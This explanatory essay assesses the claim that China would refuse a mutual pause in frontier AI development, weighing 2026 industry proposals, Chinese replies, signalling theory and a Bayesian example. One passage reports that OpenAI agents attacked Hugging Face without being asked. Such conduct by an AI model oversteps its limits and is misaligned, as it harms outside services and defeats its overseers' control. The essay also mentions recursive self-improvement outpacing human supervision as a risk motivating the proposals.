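# Would China refuse to pause AI development? How to assess the claim

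## The proposals to pause AI development and how Beijing and Washington answered

Opponents of pausing the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that a pause is pointless because China will not agree to it. In February 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that opponents of AI legislation were saying "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead and beat us." He called that argument "absolutely correct", but by September 2026 he was asking the industry to slow down.

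The reply predicts both that Beijing would refuse to pause and that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. Either prediction could be true without the other. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the second as a common intuition and disputes it, but leaves open what Beijing would sign.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips) used to train and run AI models. Anthropic, in a May 2026 paper on competition with China, called compute "the most important ingredient", which is why export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, come up in nearly every argument about a pause. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and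 adapt, and a pause cannot recall the copies people already have. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit or pull ahead?*, compares releasing such a model to publishing a recipe in full, whereas the owner of a closed model sells only the finished dish.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest idea. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, although the Trump administration also uses the word for AI in general. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors with little human involvement. It was the main worry behind the American proposals of 2026, because such systems might advance too fast for people to supervise them.

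### Kinds of pause

A pause in AI development can be unilateral, mutual or conditional. In a unilateral pause, one country or company stops regardless of what the others do. A mutual pause binds each side only while the others keep to it, so it depends on verification, which is how the parties check on one another. In a conditional pause, one party states in advance the terms on which it will stop or restart.

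Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a conditional pause that would begin without waiting for anyone else to agree. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research and development should stop as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and that negotiators should then try very hard for an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

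A Chinese refusal would make a mutual pause impossible. A unilateral pause would still be possible but would have greater downsides. Under Lifland's plan, the negotiators try to find out whether China refuses.

A halt also differs from a slowdown, which lets work continue at a lower rate, for instance by making a company wait some weeks before it uses a new model to help build the next one. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, which would halt work on only one kind of AI. The letter drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety. Nearly everything American AI companies and their staff proposed in 2026 was a slowdown or preparation for one.

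### The proposals of June and July 2026

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how much of its own research and engineering the company had handed to its Claude models. According to the report, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, though people still chose which problems to work on. Favaro and Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

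They argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but they did not ask anyone to stop. They promised research into the systems that a credible pause would require. Anthropic "expect[ed]" that it would slow down or temporarily pause if means of verification existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

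Such an agreement would require several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark conceded that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. They wrote that one lab could pause on its own immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would change who the front-runner is without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. Their text does not mention China.

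Press accounts varied in how much of this they kept. The headline of *Fortune*'s article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan 2026), added that the company "urges a global pause on development", which overstates a report about having the option to pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* was more accurate, opening with the statement that companies at the frontier should be ready to slow down. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of warning about the end of humanity and then racing ahead anyway, in a post quoted by Outlook Business.

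China's Foreign Ministry spoke about AI the next day, 5 June. *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026), a report in the state-owned *China Daily*, paraphrases the question put to the spokeswoman, Mao Ning. It concerned Western media talk of a China–US AI race that might harden into rival blocs, and mentioned recent joint projects between Chinese and American companies. Mao replied that AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and should not slide into confrontation. In this account, neither the question nor the reply touched on Anthropic or on slowing down, so her remarks are evidence of how the ministry talks about AI in general, not of a refusal of the June proposal.

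In the last week of July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The count soon passed 1,200. The signatories said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted in Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. They addressed only Washington, though an international effort would presumably have to involve Beijing at some point.

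Washington had by then held back individual models. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had comparable capabilities. Those measures restricted who could use finished models but did not limit the training of new ones.

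### Amodei's essay and the replies of September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than his company had in June, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason he gave was that AI's growing ability to help build its successors had been drastically speeding up progress since roughly the summer. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

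He was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps, each with different parties and different conditions:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require it of the others.
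- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would be legally difficult for competitors to arrange and would need government support.
- The United States and other democracies attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", with due attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

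The plan involves China only at the third step, which is also the vaguest. It includes no draft terms that Beijing could accept or decline.

Amodei insisted that the slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. To prevent that, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported, he backed restrictions on advanced chips and chip-making equipment going to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese readers therefore received a proposal that combined a slowdown by American companies with measures to hold Chinese companies back. In an interview the following day, he said that his plan's hardest dilemma would arise if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'*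 (2026), a Brazilian report.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk backed the essay. Trump rejected it on 13 September. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (the English wording is from Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The same weekend, *Global Times*, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, a phrase Alberto wrongly attributes to Xi Jinping.

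On Monday, 14 September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about calls to slow the development of frontier models and about the concern that a Chinese advantage in AI could "pose grave danger" to the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) attributes a matching claim to Amodei's essay, so this time the ministry was responding to the slowdown proposal, or at least to a question based on it. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, quoted Guo's reply: "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". He added that this would serve no one's interests. NDTV Profit also reported the ministry as saying that AI bore on the "well-being of all humanity" and that countries should promote its development openly and inclusively.

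Both outlets presented Guo's answer as China pushing back against a slowdown, and its tone supports that reading. But in the remarks they quote, Guo does not say that China would refuse a mutual pause, or name terms on which it would accept one. The question also tied the slowdown to a claim that Chinese success would endanger the world, and he did not address the two separately.

Mint reported that on the same Monday, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, that the talk of AI taking over was a "hoax". He added that its promoters were playing into the hands of people who did not want American AI to succeed, and "that could also be China". His remarks came within three days of a Chinese state newspaper describing the slowdown as an American scheme against China.

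### Shenzhen, a second essay and Hong Kong

Trump repeated his position in China, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In remarks reported on 19 November, he told leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", and that "we won't allow that to happen". SI is his abbreviation for superintelligence, but he was plainly referring to existing AI, since he said that Americans had just invented it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also reports that he conceded the technology has "some bad elements" which need careful management. He did not mention a pause agreed between Washington and Beijing, but "anything to control or stifle SI" is broad enough to include one.

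Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, saying that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he was ready to extend the delay if the safety work had not advanced enough. Lifland's median estimate is that this small unilateral pause would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Amodei also proposed that American law require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

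Amodei still opposed an actual pause. He wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits were great, and he believed that AI could be built safely. Only the first reason would lose its force if China paused too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wanted Amodei to say outright whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspected that the answer was no. If Mowshowitz is right, the best-known American advocate of slowing down would himself decline the mutual pause that people expect China to refuse.

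Chinese specialists discussed the subject at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Kanchwala (2026) summarised the discussion in an Indian newspaper on 3 December, drawing on coverage in the *South China Morning Post*. The article is headlined *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier AI Development*, but the speakers she names are heads of research institutes. The one closest to policy was Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy.

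"Development is paramount," said Gao, who thought that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. But he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern similar to the Americans'. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that even the developers of the strongest models might be unable to predict when a model would exceed its limits. The panel objected to a general slowdown. Kanchwala does not report anyone asking whether China should join one if the United States were also bound by it.

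### Whether any government has offered China a mutual pause

Every American proposal in this sequence came from a company, its employees or its chief executive, and none could bind the United States. President Trump, who could have taken up their ideas, spoke against them in September and November. After he met Xi in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents, neither of which pauses development. Kanchwala describes the current status of both as unclear.

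Nothing on this list is a formal offer, which would come from a government and specify which activities would stop, for how long, and what each side could inspect. The press accounts of Guo's answer and of the Hong Kong forum mention no such offer to Beijing from Washington or anyone else, though a government could have made one confidentially. The Chinese replies on record respond to essays and statements by American businesspeople, and Guo's came in answer to a reporter at a press briefing.

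## What a refusal shows about what a government would accept

No government is known to have offered a mutual pause, so anyone who says that China would refuse one is reasoning from its replies to something else. How much those replies show depends on what "China will not agree" means. It can mean at least five things, and each leads to different predictions about what Beijing would do next.

### Five meanings of "China will not agree"

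1. China prefers racing even to a mutual pause. It would then turn down an equal offer with good inspection as firmly as it turned down Amodei's essay, and it would meet each improvement in the terms with a fresh objection. Only a change in its view of the danger, or of its own chances in the race, would move it.
2. China would sign and then cheat. A government planning this has every reason to sound keen, because it gains most when its rival really stops. It would welcome declarations and resist inspectors.
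3. China would pause if it trusted the United States to do the same. It would ask how it could check on American labs, want small reciprocal steps before large ones, and grow more willing as the checks improved.
4. China rejects these terms, or this proposer. Its complaints would single out particular features, such as export controls or a company's authorship. Its answer would change once somebody removed them, even if the amount of slowing down stayed the same.
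5. China is bargaining for a better price. It would keep its public position vague, go on talking in private, link the pause to things it wants anyway, and settle late, much as Japan did over warships in 1921.

Several of these can be true together, since a government can distrust its rival and bargain with it at the same time. Beijing may also have no settled view. Guo Jiakun answered two days after Amodei's essay came out, and the leadership seems unlikely to have worked out its position on a mutual pause in that time.

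The prediction that China would cheat is in tension with the prediction that it will never sign. Someone who expects cheating should expect Beijing to say yes, so the hostile replies of September are slight evidence against cheating, unless Beijing thought that inspectors would catch it. An agreement can also deter states that plan to cheat. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, names creating commitments and serving as costly signals as two of the main ways institutions might influence states. Accepting intrusive inspection could be a costly signal, because a state that meant to cheat would lose far more by letting inspectors in than an honest one would.

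### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement for which the speaker faces no penalty if it is false. It can still carry information when the speaker and listener want similar things. "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models how much. In the model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects the sender. The further their interests diverge, the vaguer a message has to be for the receiver to believe it, and beyond a certain point the receiver can't believe any message.

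Suppose, for example, that Beijing needs a concession of some size between 0 and 1 before it will pause, and Washington thinks every size equally likely. Washington wants to offer exactly what Beijing needs, while Beijing wants 0.1 more than it needs. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the offer and what it wants. If Washington believed whatever figure Beijing stated, Beijing would inflate it, and Washington would learn to ignore it.

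Beijing can credibly say no more than "a little" or "a lot". It says "a little" when it needs less than 0.3, and Washington offers 0.15. Otherwise it says "a lot", and Washington offers 0.65. Beijing wants 0.1 more than it needs, so when it needs exactly 0.3 it would like 0.4, which is equally far from both offers. When it needs less than that it prefers the lower offer, and when it needs more it prefers the higher one, so it gains nothing by lying. More generally, if Beijing wants b more than it needs, the threshold is 1/2 − 2b, which falls to zero when b reaches 1/4. From that point Beijing would say "a lot" whatever it needed, so Washington would learn nothing and offer 0.5.

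In the example, "a lot" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. A public refusal is just as imprecise, because it can come from a government that would never pause or from one that wants slightly better terms. Crawford and Sobel's model also has a single receiver, whereas Guo was speaking to Chinese companies and the developing countries that Beijing courts as well as to Washington, so some of what he said may have had little to do with Washington.

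Friendly statements should be discounted as much as refusals, because a government can easily support discussions whatever it intends to do about its own laboratories. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many such statements, including a Foreign Ministry initiative of October 2023 that supported discussing an international institution to govern AI within the United Nations. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding China willing.

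### Costly signals, and whether Beijing could easily change its mind

A signal is costly if a state with other intentions would lose too much by imitating it. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea, in the 1950s, that states can make commitments more credible by tying their own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. A leader who sinks costs spends money up front, for instance by mobilising troops, and can't recover it whatever happens. A leader who ties hands loses only by backing down, because a domestic audience punishes the retreat.

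In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war. Fearon noted the puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply to every real case.

Fearon's two tests were meant for threats and commitments, but they also work for a refusal. To sink costs in refusing a pause, Beijing would have to give up something it would have kept if it were open to one. Heavy spending on AI does not qualify, because a government that would gladly join a mutual pause would still spend heavily until there was one. Breaking off talks with Washington would come closer, because a government that hoped for a deal would want to keep them going. But on 28 September, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026),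 Guo said that China wanted to continue the exchanges on AI, on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

Beijing has also not committed itself to refusing a pause in a way that would be hard to reverse. Xi Jinping could do that by announcing that China would never accept a limit on training frontier models, or the legislature could write that position into law. Guo's reply of 14 September condemned "fearmongering" and "vicious competition", and a spokesman could later welcome an agreed pause as the cure for both.

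Public opinion might still make it awkward for Beijing to reverse a refusal. In "Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises" (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of government inaction when it followed an explicit threat of force, so Chinese leaders can face something like Fearon's audience costs. But respondents approved of vague threats that the government didn't carry out. If people react to AI diplomacy as they do to these disputes, which nobody has shown, dropping a vague complaint about American motives would draw little public disapproval.

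The official press has also printed the arguments that the government would need to justify a reversal. In February 2026, months before the American proposals, a commentator for the Communist Party's *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about the 2025 open letter on superintelligence. *China Daily* ran excerpts, with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. In *Superintelligence development* (Jin 2026), Zeng said it was "better to slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety" and that the countries with the most advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence. The interview shows that recommending a slowdown was permissible, though one scientist's views do not show that the leadership agrees.

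By Fearon's standard, the American refusal is the firmer of the two, because Trump vowed it in person before other leaders at the Shenzhen summit. But American voters seem unlikely to punish him for changing course. China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), a column by Zhou Shuchun, cites a poll in which 61% of American respondents opposed building data centres for AI. People who oppose data centres do not necessarily want a pause, but the poll does not suggest that a pause would outrage the public.

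### Past behaviour or present interests

Political scientists disagree about whether a state's credibility comes from its past behaviour or from its current power and interests. If past behaviour matters, a series of Chinese refusals predicts another one. If current interests matter instead, an observer should set aside the refusals and consider what China would gain or lose from the current offer.

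Daryl Press takes the second view in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). Between 1958 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly threatened to end Western access rights in Berlin and then let his deadlines pass. Press found that American and British officials still took his threats more seriously over time, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), which examines crises before the First World War, argues that people explain an adversary's unwelcome behaviour by its character and its welcome behaviour by its circumstances. An adversary therefore easily gets a reputation for stubbornness but hardly ever one for flexibility, which is a reason to distrust reputations. Americans who reason this way would attribute a Chinese refusal to China's character and a later concession to chip shortages or a weak economy.

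The habit would work in both directions. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the Chinese telecom analyst Ma Jihua told *Global Times* that American companies were calling for a slowdown because the rapid improvement of Chinese models had made them nervous. Ma attributed American restraint to pressure from China and gave no credit to concern about safety.

In response to Press and Mercer, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in "Revisiting Reputation" (2015) that studying crises alone misses much of reputation's effect, because each side has already considered the other's reputation in deciding whether to start one. In their statistical analysis, states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. They also point out that observers partly infer a state's interests from its past behaviour, which makes interests and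 past behaviour hard to separate. Anne Sartori makes a different case for reputation in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005). She argues that states caught bluffing can no longer persuade anyone with words, so they usually have reason to mean what they say.

Sartori's argument would give a plain Chinese "no" some weight, since Beijing wants other governments to believe its refusals on matters such as Taiwan. But Beijing has not plainly refused a mutual pause, and vague remarks put little of its reputation at stake. Nearly all the evidence on whether reputation matters also concerns threats of force, which differ from decisions to limit a technology. Even people who think reputation matters accept that current interests do too, so a forecast should start from what China now wants and can do, and use its record as a check.

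### What the Chinese critics objected to

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), written in June by five researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre, is the fullest Chinese critique. *Global Times* and *China Daily* attacked Amodei's essay in September. A university centre does not set policy, and the two state newspapers are a better guide to the official line than to what leaders would accept. Their objections are still useful because some would disappear if the terms of a pause changed.

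**Commercial motive.** The Fudan researchers note that Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock-market listing on 1 June, a week after a funding round valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic published its report on recursive self-improvement three days after the filing. The researchers add that figures meant to show danger also show investors how capable Claude is. According to Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*, Liu Shaoshan, of a robotics institute in Shenzhen, said of the September essay that AI companies become more valuable if people believe AI will decide national security.

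Some of the Fudan researchers' argument is weak. They fault Amodei for not signing a 2023 open letter that called for a pause, and they treat the June report as a call to pause when the company had asked only for the option. Nobody could accuse the American government of being about to sell shares, but an offer from it would still raise some suspicion. The Fudan researchers also cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. Beijing would have at least as much reason to distrust an offer from that agency's government as one from Anthropic.

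The objection that a pause would preserve an American lead has a firm basis in Amodei's own words. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes him as wanting to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told *Global Times* that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while seeking to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Ma Jihua thought that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Anthropic later delayed its training run by six weeks, a small counterexample to Ma's claim.

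Dropping the export controls from the plan would address only part of this complaint, because a freeze that treated both countries identically would still preserve whatever gap existed on the day it began. A ceiling at the level of today's best models would suit China better, since Chinese companies could keep working until they reached it, but Washington would like it less for the same reason.

**Exclusion from rule-making.** *China Daily*'s editorial of 14 September compared the American companies' plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It added that "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" (The Straits Times, *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*). *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to shut China out of AI governance, and argued that excluding it from global innovation would increase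 the risk of losing control of AI (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). The Foreign Ministry makes the same complaint more mildly, with Mao Ning asking countries not to form exclusive groups (UA.News, *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*).

An invitation would do more to answer this objection than to answer any of the others. The difficulty would be agreeing on a venue, because Guo said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and Trump's opposition to global regulation seems to rule that out.

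**Difficulty of checking.** The Fudan researchers write that companies can train models covertly in private data centres, that outsiders can hardly detect a new algorithm, and that no independent body exists to inspect either. They note that in May eight American technology firms agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, to which Chinese inspectors would presumably not have access. They also doubt that a treaty could keep up with models that change every few weeks or months, or cover thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups.

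Better inspection terms could solve some of these problems, and a limit on compute might stay useful longer than a limit on named models. The small developers would remain a problem under any terms. But a Chinese government that badly wanted a pause would still raise every one of these points, as Anthropic did with the first, so the objection is almost no evidence about whether China is willing to pause.

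A few statements object to slowing down at all, so changing the terms of a proposed pause would not answer them. The Fudan researchers write that "No state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities", and Gao Wen considers development "paramount". Gong Ke compares AI with civil aviation, where, as Kanchwala reports, he sees strict safety rules coexisting with steady innovation. If rules can make AI safe without slowing it, a pause has no purpose.

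Even these refusals leave some room for an agreement. The Fudan sentence generalises about every state, but states have limited their own weapons by treaty before. One objection in the same passage is that a pause would rest "solely on corporate consensus" and lack state-level enforcement, which an agreement between governments could supply. Cai Cuihong of the same Fudan centre argues in *China Daily* that cooperation between China and the United States is crucial to building practical guardrails (Cai, in *Shared safety responsibility*). Zhou favours steering over brakes in the column's title but concedes that fears of AI outrunning human control are "not entirely unfounded".

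The *China Daily* editorial was hostile but also conciliatory. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes its charge that the Americans wanted "to blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It also quotes the editorial's advice that the two countries should "cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", and its mention of the AI-safety dialogue planned for that month. This is consistent with a government preparing to bargain, but also with one that would like to talk about safety indefinitely without ever accepting a limit. The editorial doesn't state what China would want in return for accepting a limit, which would help to distinguish the two.

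### How far a refusal should move an estimate

We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds someone gave a hypothesis beforehand by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose an observer starts at even odds between China opposing any pause and China being willing to accept an equal, verified one. All the probabilities below are invented.

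| What Beijing does | Probability if it opposes any pause | Probability if it would accept an equal, checked pause | Resulting probability that it opposes any pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a plan tied to export controls | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Rejects an equal official offer | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Accepts an equal official offer | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

In the first row the ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so the odds move from 1:1 to 1.1:1, a probability of 0.52. The rejection barely distinguishes the two kinds of government because both would almost certainly reject a plan that kept advanced chips from them. In the second row the ratio is about 3.2, which raises the probability to 0.76. It rises no further because the table gives a government open to an equal pause a 0.30 chance of turning down the first fair offer, since it might mistrust the offer or hope for a better one.

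Someone could reasonably give the September replies more weight. Guo could have said, without giving anything up, that China would slow down if America did, but he didn't. An observer who thinks a willing China would probably have said so might lower the 0.90 to 0.60, which raises the result to 0.62. That is a real increase, but it is still far from supporting the claim that "China will never agree".

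Repeated rejections are easy to overcount. Ten independent rejections, each with a ratio of 1.1, would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.72. But ten editorials that follow the same official line on the same essay are not independent, and should count as roughly one rejection.

Welcoming statements are no better than refusals as evidence of what a government would accept. Suppose China would offer to continue the AI dialogue with probability 0.95 if it were open to a pause, and 0.85 if it opposed any pause. Guo's remarks of 28 September would then lower the probability that China opposes any pause from 0.50 to 0.47.

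The conclusion also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. An observer who began 90% sure that China opposes any pause would be 91% sure after China rejected the plan tied to export controls. If China accepted an official offer on equal terms, the same observer would drop to 39%.

That last figure depends on the assumption that a China opposed to any pause would hardly ever sign one. Suppose the probability that it would sign, intending to cheat, were 0.30 instead of 0.05. An observer who started at even odds and then saw China accept would put the probability of outright opposition at 0.30, compared with 0.07 in the table. Inspections strict enough to deter a government that planned to cheat from signing would lower that probability again.

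## Who says China will not pause, and how such claims have held up

Few people have said outright that Beijing would refuse a mutual pause. The clearest statements date from the spring of 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI companies, opposed the halt because it would "simply benefit China". John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a defence conference, "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas." Both men assumed that Chinese laboratories would ignore the letter.

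In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on while the United States stopped.

More often, the prediction is part of a larger argument about a race. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual form of the argument, which is that China would race whatever the United States did, so the United States should race too and not bother with diplomacy. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises the resulting debate, in which one speaker keeps proposing a mutual pause and the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. It quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that "also needs to be signed by China", and adds that almost nobody wants a unilateral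 pause. Lifland's plan to stop first and negotiate afterwards is now an exception.

### The claimants and what they wanted

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects what many of the best-known claimants said, and what they stood to gain.

| Who | Their words | Policy they favoured | Their stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan to win the race | Scale AI got a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
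| Alex Karp, head of Palantir | "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI" | More Pentagon spending on AI | Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | The greatest risk is that "China wins global dominance" | No AI safety regulation | His firm invests in AI companies |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China "could surpass us economically and militarily" | Tighter export controls | Anthropic competes with Chinese developers |
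| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Looser export controls | Nvidia sells the chips |
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | Winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack" | More exports, fewer rules | He has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI |

None of these people was discussing whether Beijing would sign any agreement. They also drew opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China and Nvidia wanted to sell them, so the rivalry can't decide between the two policies.

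Politicians of both US parties describe AI as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Biden's farewell address, where he said "America — not China" must lead AI development, although he also asked for safeguards. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Biden's officials mostly used the rivalry to justify export controls, and Trump's to justify removing regulations.

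Some pessimistic analysts have no obvious commercial motive. The historian Niall Ferguson, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, wrote in June 2026 that there was "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries (Ferguson (2026)). That described the diplomacy fairly at the time, but it leaves open which government was the obstacle.

### The China argument in lobbying

Mark Zuckerberg used the argument in 2018, when senators questioned him about the misuse of Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. According to Transformer, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The senators were considering privacy rules, and nobody had proposed slowing AI down.

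In 2024 California's legislature took up SB 1047, a bill to make developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. On a campaign website financed by Andreessen's firm, opponents told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". This is the same argument made against a pause, although testing is a much smaller demand. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses.

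OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, by Transformer's count. One proposal concerned copyright, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also notes that OpenAI opposed rules on training with copyrighted material by saying they would hurt America's chances against China.

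The argument has since moved into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen's firm launched Leading the Future, a political action committee that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has launched two committees of its own and funds the American Edge Project, whose advertisements warned of a race with China. The AI Now Institute, a long-standing critic of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" in *AI Arms Race 2.0*.

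In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in private that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The story comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", which they discussed on a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official concluded that Altman was using the claim as a "sales pitch".

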